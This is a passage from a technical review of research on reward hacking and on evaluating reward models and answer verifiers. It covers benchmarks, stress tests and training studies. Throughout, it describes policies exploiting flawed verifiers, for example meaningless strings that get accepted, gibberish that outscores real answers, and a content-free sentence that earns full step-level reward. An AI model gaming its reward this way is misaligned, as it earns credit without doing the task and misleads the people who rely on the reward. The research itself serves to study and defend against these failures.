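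Because GRPO compares responses within a group, training makes an exploit more likely only if the verifier accepts it more often than the average response to the same problem. On hard problems, the vulnerable verifiers accepted about 20% of responses early in training, so a string with a 63% acceptance rate earned far more reward than an honest attempt. A string with a 13% rate earned less, so training would discourage it. On easier problems, the verifiers accepted 61% to 67% of responses, so even the 63% string had little or no advantage. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in any run on the easier problems.

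Accuracy was a poor predictor of which exploits would succeed. It ranked a successful exploit above an unsuccessful one with probability 0.38, worse than guessing, compared with 0.97 for exposure. The comparison puts accuracy at somewhat of a disadvantage, because accuracy has a single value for each verifier and can't distinguish between exploits in the same run. Still, a verifier can score 97.9% on ordinary answers and accept a meaningless string most of the time, much like the reward model with a rare exploit in the earlier illustration.

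The results are less natural because the exploits were planted, making up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main experiment. Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests in which planted exploits made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit each time. These experiments show which exploits spread once a policy produces them regularly, but not how often policies start producing them on their own. The two 1.5B verifiers also still used different prompts, so the rerun doesn't show how much fine-tuning contributed.

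### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

A verifier can make a false negative error, by rejecting a correct answer, or a false positive error, by accepting a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how the two affect training when they occur at random. The key quantity is

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

With rewards of 0 and 1, J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. If J is positive, the verifier's errors mostly slow the policy's learning. More training doesn't help if J is zero, and makes the policy worse if J is negative. A rule-based verifier that accepts 86% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones has a J of about 0.86, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

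False positives often did more damage than false negatives at the same J. For coding problems at J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report that the policy scored 14.6 when most of the verifier's errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 when the verifier made no errors.

The difference can be much larger if a policy can learn to trigger the errors. Egashira and colleagues built an arithmetic verifier that rejected every answer written in English. It initially rejected almost all correct answers, which delayed learning, but one policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

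They also built a verifier that accepted wrong answers close to the correct value. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so the rewards hardly varied and learning stalled. When they halved the range by accepting only values on one side of the correct answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start but the final policy was worse. They think the one-sided range taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

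A policy can often avoid a verifier's false negatives by expressing a correct answer differently, but it still has to solve the problem to earn a reward. If it can exploit a false positive, it can earn the reward without solving the problem. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a related pattern among classifiers used to penalize reward hacking in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Less accurate classifiers with random errors matched or beat more accurate ones with errors that the policy could exploit.

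False negatives still harm training. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject from its rewards. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which correcting a rule-based verifier's false negatives raised the policy's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. A developer who avoids learned verifiers altogether misses such gains.

### Where accuracy predicted the final policy

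The strongest evidence for choosing verifiers by accuracy comes from PRIME, a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to university-level problems. A verifier has to decide whether the final answer is correct and whether the derivation supports it. Wang and colleagues kept only solutions that a strong model judged inconsistently over eight attempts, which removed the easy cases.

One study trained two Qwen3 base models with PPO, using five verifiers whose accuracies on PRIME ranged from 73% to 82%. The policy received a reward only if its answer was correct and the verifier approved the derivation.

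| Verifier | PRIME accuracy | Average score, 8B policy | Average score, 14B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | – | 17.1 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 65.9% | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Across the five model-based verifiers, PRIME accuracy explained 94% of the variation in the 8B policy's scores and 92% of the variation in the 14B policy's. With only five verifiers, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations extend down to about 0.6 and 0.5.

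Wang and colleagues left the rule-based verifier out of this calculation. Including it, using their published scores, lowers the explained variation to 59% for the 8B policy and 85% for the 14B policy. The rule-based verifier had by far the lowest accuracy on PRIME, yet the 8B policy trained with it beat those trained with CompassVerifier-32B and Qwen3-4B. It loses accuracy on PRIME when it rejects correct answers in unusual formats, and these errors may affect training less than they affect the benchmark score.

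Part of the benefit also came from checking the derivation. When GPT-OSS-120B checked only the final answer, the 8B policy averaged 37.1 instead of 41.7. PRIME tests the skill this training reward depends on, which may help explain why its scores predicted the results so well.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure the gap between proxy and gold reward. They interpret the steadily rising training reward as a sign of stable training, but exploitation would also raise it. Their runs lasted only 300 steps, whereas the tuned verifier in the DeepScaleR experiment appeared sound until about step 450.

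## Stress tests on fixed reward models

Training runs against answer verifiers sometimes took hundreds of steps to reveal a weakness. In a stress test, researchers look for weaknesses in a finished reward model without training a policy against it. They either edit responses or search for bad ones that the model scores highly. The mildest tests change a response's wording or style but not its meaning. Others use bad responses designed by people to look good, such as the non-answers that Huang, Zeng and colleagues wrote for verifiers. In the most demanding tests, an automated search keeps adjusting responses to raise their scores.

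### Rewording a familiar benchmark

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the prompts and responses in the first RewardBench. Some, such as paraphrases and typing errors, resemble ordinary variation in text. Others are more adversarial, such as code comments that praise the wrong program and criticize the right one. None should affect which response is better, so a robust reward model would rank each pair as before. The paper tested seven scalar reward models and three generative judges, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. The table gives the accuracy of three scalar models before and after four of the changes.

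| Change | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90% → 76% | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 93% → 80% | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Misleading comments in code | 96% → 10% | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |
| A jailbreak prompt added to safety items | 91% → 90% | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% |

The mathematics results show a flaw in RewardBench as well as in the reward models. Every correct mathematics solution in RewardBench presents its final answer in one format and every wrong solution uses another, so a reward model can score well by recognizing the format. Swapping the formats lowered Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 20 points.

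The scalar model with the highest accuracy before a change was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes. The models also had different weaknesses. InternLM2-20B was the most robust on mathematics and code, but one jailbreak prompt made it score the harmful answer higher on most safety items. Any overall robustness score would therefore depend on which changes the test included.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. This model was 2 to 6 points less accurate than a standard model in all four sections of the original RewardBench, but 3 to 4 points more accurate in three of the four sections on the altered items. They used both reward models for best-of-64 selection and fine-tuned policies on the selected responses. A language model judge preferred the outputs obtained with the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59%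 of comparisons, and the advantage remained when the two responses had almost the same length. A developer choosing by RewardBench score would have picked the standard model. However, the experiment compared only one pair of reward models, and it measured final quality, not how the gap between proxy and gold reward grew.

### Hand-built hacked responses

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which contains 1,203 pairs of responses. Each pair has a good response and a "hacked" one that looks at least as good but has a serious flaw. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys prepared the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The flaws include invented sources, missing steps in a legal argument, and reasoning slanted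 to suit the user. The other 419 pairs come from the harder chat section of the first RewardBench, where the worse response may answer a slightly different question or hide an error under polished writing.

The researchers tested eight scalar reward models on 967 of the pairs and recorded how often each preferred the good response. The table splits this rate by the source of the pairs, using the published results for each category. It also gives accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The RewardBench scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), except the score for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from Razin and colleagues.

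| Reward model | All pairs | Professional pairs | Pairs from RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 80.5% | 88.8% | 54.7% | 93.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 69.4% | 93.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 79.9% | 82.7% | 76.4% | 62.7% | 90.2 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1% | 66.1% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 90.9 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 71.8% | 77.9% | 63.7% | 50.5% | – |
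| RM-Mistral-7B | 71.0% | 80.7% | 58.5% | 44.4% | – |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 70.0% | 73.7% | 65.2% | 59.6% | – |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.0% | 56.9% | 85.2 |

Results on some flaws were much worse than the averages. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose the good response in only 21.4% of pairs where the hacked response had dropped appropriate caveats, but in every pair where the hacked response had reversed the burden of proof. A strong preference for answers without caveats could matter in training, because a policy can leave caveats out of almost any answer.

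The five reward models with a RewardBench score rank in almost the same order on RewardHackBench. This is weak evidence that ordinary accuracy predicts resistance to hacked responses, because over 40% of RewardHackBench's test pairs come from RewardBench. On the professional pairs alone, the rank correlation with RewardBench falls to 0.1. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between RewardHackBench and RM-Bench's hard comparisons is 0.26, below the about 0.74 needed for significance at the 5% level.

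The two parts of RewardHackBench also rank the models differently, with a rank correlation of 0.02. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, for example, ranks second on the RewardBench pairs and last on the professional ones. With only eight models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. Still, these results give no reason to think that one score could capture a model's resistance to hacked responses.

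InternLM2-20B scored lower overall than a 3B and an 8B model, and Liu, Bo and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't solve the problem. But the 20B model narrowly led on the professional pairs and fell behind mainly on responses that answered the wrong question. It also scored 10 points higher overall than the 1.8B model from the same family.

Liu and colleagues used RewardHackBench to test HARVE, their method for repairing a reward model without retraining it. A scalar reward model scores a response by multiplying its internal representation of the response by a list of weights. HARVE takes pairs of responses in which the model preferred the hacked one, finds how their representations typically differ, and reduces the weight on those differences. Average accuracy on the categories it targeted rose by 21.1 percentage points. Seven of the eight models also improved on RM-Bench's hard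 comparisons, although the researchers had used RM-Bench when choosing how strongly to edit the weights. They didn't use the edited models to train a policy or select responses, so the effect on reward hacking remains unknown.

### Automated search

Both benchmarks test only for weaknesses that people thought to include. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates the discovery of weaknesses. From 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six features that the reward model may overvalue, including redundant elaboration and prestigious language, though all six are still features of readable text.

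In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model to attack reward models, scrambling its output into gibberish before the target reward model scored it. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers to the 100 test prompts scored 17.5 on average. With one form of scrambling, the gibberish averaged 43.8 and all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt; with another form, 97.6% of samples did.

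Random strings of tokens received an average reward of −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers. Scrambled responses outscored those answers only 1.1% of the time before the attacker's training. The reward model therefore correctly gave low scores to nearly all gibberish, and only optimization led to the exceptions. Benchmarks of ordinary responses don't include gibberish, and a benchmark of random nonsense would probably miss the exceptions too.

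An ordinary policy would be unlikely to produce such gibberish. To overcome a KL penalty of strength β, an exploit with starting probability p needs a reward lead of about β·log(1/p), which grows as p falls. If a policy gave each token in a 2,048-token string of gibberish a probability of one in a thousand, log(1/p) would be about 14,000, and a lead of 26 points would be enough only if β were below 0.002. Many similar strings might score equally well, which would raise their combined probability. Without a KL penalty, the exploit wouldn't need this lead, but the policy would still have to find the gibberish by sampling.

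Partial progress may not earn much reward either. With the second form of scrambling, the first 1,792 tokens of the attack responses scored about 7, well below GPT-5's average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. The attacker didn't face the same obstacle as an ordinary policy, because the scrambling turned its fluent text into gibberish from the first step.

### Exploits that training doesn't find

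Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured the gap between the reward model flaws that a search can find and those that ordinary training finds. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained 8-billion-parameter proxies on its labels. For the search, they trained an attacking policy to write responses that the target proxy scored highly and a second proxy scored poorly. For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

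An attack counted as successful if the target preferred the attacking response over another response and the gold model preferred the other. On new prompts, the search succeeded every time and the overtrained policy succeeded 7.6% of the time. A stricter test required the response to score above the starting policy's average on the proxy and nearly two standard deviations below that policy's average on the gold reward. The search still succeeded every time, but the overtrained policy's success rate fell to 1.3%.

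Unlike ordinary training, the search made four attempts per prompt and kept the most promising one. It also earned reward for disagreement between the two proxies, which steered it towards bad responses. An ordinary policy earns reward only for a high score, which it can often get by writing a better response. The existence of an exploit on every prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often a policy in training will use one.

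Repairing the weaknesses found by search also delayed reward hacking in ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacking responses to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, and repeated the process until the search stopped working. Policies could then train for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

### Step-level reward models, from edits to training

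In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the same families of reward model with edits, an automated search and a training run. They studied step-level (process) reward models, which score each step of a solution, not just the whole response. Skywork's models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the score after the last step as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to locate the first error, so they used the lowest step score. For a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the first rule gives a reward of 0.8 and the second gives 0.4.

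The edits changed thousands of mathematics solutions or their questions. A good model's score should barely move when only the wording changes and should fall sharply when the reasoning no longer holds. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
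| Reordered within steps | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording had little effect on either model's scores, and both models missed many errors. On these averages, Qwen-7B seems better at detecting changed numbers and false assumptions. The results are less clear for solutions paired with a different question. According to the paper's text, Skywork-7B usually penalized the mismatch heavily and Qwen-7B's scores hardly changed, but the paper's averages show a larger fall for Qwen-7B.

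The researchers used the reward models' gradients to search for up to 100 tokens to add to each of eight flawed solutions from the AIME 2024 competition. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition. These are the average scores without and with 100 added tokens.

| Reward model | 2024 solutions, used in the search | 2025 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
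| Skywork-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

Skywork-1.5B was easy to exploit, and the same tokens worked on new problems. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Qwen-7B resisted the attack entirely, probably because raising one step's score doesn't help if another step's score is lower. But the search ended with a lower score than adding no tokens would have given, so the search method may have been poor.

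The training run used GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the 2024 competition problems, with a step-level model as the only source of reward. When Skywork-1.5B supplied the reward, it rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. When Qwen-7B supplied it, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics, which contains no wrong step to penalize.

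The reward model that had best resisted the search failed fastest and most completely in training. The search could only add tokens to an existing flawed solution, so it could not find that omitting the solution earns full reward. None of the eight edits tested this either. The exploit was much simpler than anything the search was designed to find, and a policy could produce it very easily.

The researchers rephrased the other policy's solutions to the 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how it had raised its reward. The average score from Skywork-1.5B fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246, so the wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it probably doesn't reflect sound reasoning either, because the policy solved almost none of the training problems.

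Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, but rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered them by 0.17. A reward model may be insensitive to wording in ordinary text and still reward wording that a policy has optimized, which limits what the wording edits can establish. The comparison isn't exact, because the edits used Skywork-7B and the training run used Skywork-1.5B.

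The problems were also far too hard for the policy, which solved almost none at the start. Accuracy could therefore barely fall, and GRPO had few correct solutions to reinforce. On easier problems, the same reward models might have guided the policy better. The experiment shows that a policy can learn severe exploits quickly during training, but not how often this would happen with a policy suited to the task.

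### Stress-test scores and hacking in training

No published study appears to have correlated stress-test scores with reward hacking during training across reward models. Such a study would need many training runs, and *Reward Under Attack* trained policies against only two reward models. Bukharin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness was to see how long RLHF could run before hacking began.

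Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, come closest to testing the link between benchmark accuracy and robustness. They compared a standard reward model with versions trained to resist several kinds of attack. At 3 billion parameters, the standard model averaged 63.3% on two ordinary benchmarks, and a moderately hardened version averaged 62.9%. One attack searched for simple edits to a rejected response, such as deleting or swapping characters, that would raise its score above the chosen response's. It succeeded in 93.3% of cases against the standard model and 62.7% against the hardened one. Another attack, which replaced words with plausible alternatives, still succeeded 97% of the time against the hardened model, though it needed more edits.

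They then trained policies against standard and hardened reward models. Policies trained against the hardened models stayed closer to their starting point. At 8 billion parameters, a language model judge also preferred their answers in about 46% of comparisons, against 39% to 43% for the standard model's policy, with the rest tied. The most strongly hardened reward model had a higher loss on ordinary held-out pairs than the standard one, but its policy was better. This suggests that resistance to attack helped in a way that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. But the differences are small, and the experiment had no separate gold reward to show whether the standard model's policy was exploiting the reward model or had just learned less useful behaviour.

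Tamber and colleagues also found that smaller searches for attacks made reward models look misleadingly robust. Their largest searches tried 256 edited versions at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions of a response. Training on paraphrases, which had helped against most of the changes in reWordBench, gave little protection against their attacks. Resistance to one kind of attack also didn't reliably carry over to another.

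A stress test on a fixed reward model can estimate how highly the model scores an exploit, but not how often a particular policy will try that exploit. Lyu and colleagues needed both figures to predict which exploits of answer verifiers would spread.

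## Benchmarks designed to predict overoptimization

Stress tests check how a reward model scores a chosen weakness. Researchers can also measure how robust several reward models are under policy optimization, then look for a test that ranks them the same way but takes less compute. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, where the correctness of the final answer can serve as the gold reward.

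### The degree of overoptimization

They took 14 open reward models, nine that score whole responses and five that score each step. Two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote 1,024 answers to every problem in MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. Each reward model then picked its favourite from growing numbers of candidates, up to a KL divergence of 5.93 nats. Kim and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results and reduced each reward model to one number, the degree of overoptimization:

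γ = (area between the proxy curve and the gold curve) / (area under the gold curve)

The horizontal axis is the square root of the KL divergence. Both curves appear to show gold reward, despite the name "proxy curve". The appendix plots the gold reward of the selected answer, and γ is exactly 0 for the reward model that serves as the gold standard in one version of the measure. The gold curve therefore seems to show the gain from selecting answers with the gold reward itself, and the proxy curve the gain from selecting them with the reward model under test. A γ of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the gold reward does, and a γ of 1 means that it brings no gain.

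Two reward models can have the same γ even if one loses all its gains by the end of optimization and the other loses none. As a hypothetical example, let x be the square root of the KL divergence, running from 0 to 2. Selecting with the gold reward gains x(1 − 0.25x), and the area under that curve is 1.33. Selecting with the first reward model gains x(0.8 − 0.4x), which peaks at x = 1 and falls back to zero at x = 2. The area under this curve is 0.53, so γ = (1.33 − 0.53)/1.33 = 0.60. Selecting with the second reward model gains x(0.4 − 0.1x), which is always 40% of the gold gain and rises all the way to x = 2. The area under this curve is also 0.53, so γ is again 0.60.

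γ therefore measures how much quality a reward model fails to deliver, whether or not the gold reward ever falls. In the earlier model of independent, normally distributed noise, γ equals 1 − √d, where d is the share of the proxy gain that is real. A reward model with 75% accuracy would have a γ of 0.29 even though optimization never makes its policy worse.

In the published figures, γ closely tracks final quality. For the MetaMATH policy, a linear fit between γ and the share of MATH500 problems solved with best-of-64 explains 99% of the variation (r² = 0.99). Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 evaluations per reward model (500 problems × 1,024 answers), while best-of-64 takes 32,000 and ranks these reward models in almost the same order.

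### Sixteen ways to build the benchmark

To find a substitute that takes less compute, Kim and colleagues built 16 benchmarks from the MATH500 problems. The benchmarks differ in who wrote the correct and wrong answers, how many of each there are, and how the reward model earns credit. "Rewritten" answers are human solutions that GPT-4o turned into step-by-step explanations, and "varied" answers come from a pool of more than ten language models. The last two columns give the r² between the benchmark score and γ when the gold reward is whether the answer is correct.

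| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Credit | MetaMATH policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human | 1 from unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 human | 1 from Gemma2-27B | One pair | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 human | 1 from Qwen1.5-7B | One pair | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 1 human | 1 varied | One pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 rewritten | 1 from unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 rewritten | 1 from Gemma2-27B | One pair | 0.50 | 0.40 |
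| 1 rewritten | 1 from Qwen1.5-7B | One pair | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 1 rewritten | 1 varied | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 rewritten | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | All or nothing | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1 rewritten | 3 varied | All or nothing | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | Average of pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 3 varied | Average of pairs | 0.68 | 0.69 |
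| 1 rewritten | 9 varied | All or nothing | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 1 rewritten | 9 varied | Average of pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 varied | 3 varied | All or nothing | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 varied | 3 varied | Average of pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first row is the mathematics section of the original RewardBench, and its scores are almost unrelated to γ. Human solutions average 219 tokens because they skip steps, while those from the unaligned GPT-4, which tends to be wordy, average 407. A reward model can therefore score well by preferring short solutions, whether or not they are correct. The mismatched answer formats that Wu and colleagues noticed may have provided another cue. A 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model scored 95.1% on the original pairs but 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions. It also had the worst best-of-64 result of all 14 reward models. ReasonEval-7B scored 14.8% on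 the original pairs, yet the MetaMATH policy solved 37.0% of problems with it and 26.2% with the OpenAssistant model.

Drawing wrong answers from many models also helped. With rewritten solutions as the correct answers, the r² for the MetaMATH policy was 0.18 when all the wrong answers came from unaligned GPT-4, between 0.50 and 0.75 when they came from one of four other models, and 0.82 with a mixture. A second random draw from the mixture gave the same r². Restyling one answer three times added little, because the restyled versions contain the same mistake. These gains are much larger than those Wen and colleagues got by adding responses to each prompt, perhaps because most of the improvement here came from removing misleading cues and widening the range of mistakes.

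With varied answers, all-or-nothing scoring tracked γ more closely than averaging over pairs did, for both policies. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers 5, 4 and 2, and three wrong ones 3, 1 and 0. It ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so averaging gives it 89%. All-or-nothing scoring gives it zero, because the wrong answer that scored 3 beats the correct answer that scored 2. Random guessing would get an average of 50% with pair averaging and 5% with all-or-nothing scoring.

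Part of this agreement is built into the setup, because γ comes from best-of-n on MATH500 and the benchmarks use the same 500 problems. An item that gives credit only if one correct answer outscores nine wrong ones is also itself a best-of-10 test with a single correct candidate. The results are good evidence that such items predict best-of-n selection in mathematics, which is a narrower claim than that they predict what happens in training. Kim and colleagues also compared all 16 designs on the same 14 reward models, so small differences among the top few designs mean little. The overall pattern is more reliable, since leaving out the two strongest reward models lowers the r² for the design with three varied correct and three varied wrong answers only from 0.94 to 0.89.

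They also computed γ with a strong step-level reward model as the gold reward. For the Llama policy, the resulting values add almost no independent evidence, because they are 0.567 times the answer-based values for 12 of the other 13 reward models.

### Tests on code and safety

Kim and colleagues then applied their method to code and safety. They used three good and three bad responses from varied models and averaged each reward model's credit over the good-bad pairs. Nine reward models each selected from 16 responses by the Llama policy. In code, the new benchmark predicted the quality of the selected programs better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did.

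In the safety test, good responses are refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the results, so choosing a reward model by them would have tended to select a worse one. The new benchmark had a rank correlation above 0.6, but its r² was not significant, and with nine reward models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The safety test used only 200 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini decided whether each response was a refusal, which Kim and colleagues name as a source of instability. Best-of-16 corresponds to a KL divergence of less than 2 nats, so neither test provides much evidence about stronger optimization.

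### Goodhart's law applied to the benchmark

Kim and colleagues tested whether benchmarks that track γ more closely also predict training results better. They trained the MetaMATH policy with PPO against ten of the reward models and the Llama policy against nine. Across the 16 benchmark designs, a closer match to γ generally went with better prediction of PPO results, but this pattern did not hold among the designs that matched γ best. One design had an r² of about 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached 0.83 with PPO results. They compare this pattern to Goodhart's law and advise developers to use γ as a tool for checking benchmarks, not as the goal.

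Two benchmark designs each use three varied correct and three varied wrong answers, and differ only in how they award credit. In the published scores for the MetaMATH policy, all-or-nothing scoring has an r² of 0.94 with answer-based γ and 0.74 with PPO results, while averaging over pairs of correct and wrong answers gives 0.89 and 0.83. Kim and colleagues suggest that best-of-n depends on precise ranking, whereas PPO depends more on a stable learning signal.

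A simpler explanation is that the all-or-nothing design already predicts PPO results about as well as its target, γ, does. In the same scores, γ has an r² of 0.75 with PPO results, and the design has 0.74. A benchmark that reproduced γ perfectly would also have an r² of 0.75.

The difference between 0.74 and 0.83 is also fragile. Excluding the step-level model that served as the gold standard reduces it to 0.04, and it is also 0.04 for the Llama policy. The PPO policies were hard to tell apart. Those trained from MetaMATH solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of MATH500, compared with 26.2% to 56.2% under best-of-64. On 500 problems, a score near 28% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, although testing every policy on the same problems removes some of that noise.

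Goodhart's law applies more directly when developers tune reward models to a benchmark. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warned that this could lower performance on other benchmarks and harm the policies trained afterwards. In its comparison, the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench did not score highest on a second benchmark, RMB. Qwen's developers also concluded from repeated training that existing benchmarks did not accurately predict the quality of the resulting policies. A public benchmark of varied answers would have the same problem once developers trained for it.

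### What an optimization-aware evaluation could contain

The table compares five kinds of evidence a developer could collect. The estimates of the work required assume 500 prompts, and a score is one reward model's rating of one response. A developer can sample responses from the policy once and score them with every candidate reward model.

| Evidence | Cost for each reward model | What it can miss |
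|---|---|---|
| Several correct and wrong answers from varied models | 3,000 scores with six answers per prompt, and correctness labels made once | Exploits that those models never produce |
| Comparisons among the policy's highest-scoring responses | 32,000 scores with 64 samples per prompt, and gold labels for the top few | Outputs that become common only later in training |
| Spread of scores on the policy's responses | 8,000 scores with 16 samples per prompt, and no gold labels | Whether the higher-scoring responses are better |
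| Best-of-n curve up to 1,024 candidates | 512,000 scores, and gold labels for the selected responses | Very rare exploits, and habits that spread from one prompt to another in training |
| Pilot training run | Up to hundreds of GPU-hours, and gold measurements at several checkpoints | Reversals after the pilot ends, and errors that the gold measure shares |

High-scoring responses deserve extra weight because errors among them do the most damage under strong optimization. The adjusted accuracy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* partly does this by not penalizing some errors among low-scoring responses. In that paper, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

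Reward variance is one measure of the spread of scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes two others for generative judges, which often give identical scores. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that receive the same reward. If six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. GRPO learns nothing from those groups. The paper examines both measures alongside GRPO training of two small policies. A judge with few ties could still score responses incorrectly, so a developer would also need a measure of correctness. R-Align's fidelity score could supplement that measure by checking a generative judge's stated reasons.

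Short of training, only a best-of-n curve shows whether the gold reward has begun to fall. But it can miss rare exploits, since one with a starting probability of one in a million has only about a 40% chance of appearing among 512,000 samples. The curve also can't show whether an exploit would spread between prompts during training, as wrong answers did in Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication task.

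### Forecasts that researchers checked by training

In 2026 several groups proposed evaluations and then tested them with training runs. The closest to a forecast of robustness is Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They ask how a policy will change if a developer replaces one reward model with another. Their method samples about 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with both reward models. The forecast is

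expected change in a behaviour ≈ κ × average covariance of the behaviour with (new score − old score)

The method computes the covariance within each prompt and then averages over prompts, and κ reflects how far training moves the policy. Suppose four responses to a prompt contain 5, 10, 15 and 20 headers, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. The covariance is 0.75, so the policy should write more headers. If the behaviour is instead the gap between proxy and gold reward, the formula predicts whether the new reward model will widen or narrow it.

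To test this, Wang and colleagues made eight altered reward models that rewarded features such as headers, lists and closing summaries more or less than before, and a ninth that left those rewards unchanged. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each model from six different checkpoints, for a total of 54 runs, and fixed every forecast in advance. Response length went out of control under two of the altered models, and they excluded those runs under a rule set beforehand. For the other six, the forecast explained 82% of the change in formatting and length after 200 steps.

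The gap was harder to forecast. The table gives the rank correlation between the forecast and observed changes in the gap across the six altered reward models.

| Training runs | Steps 20–30 | Around step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Repeat with equal reward spread at the start | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Repeat with GRPO | 0.89 | −0.83 |

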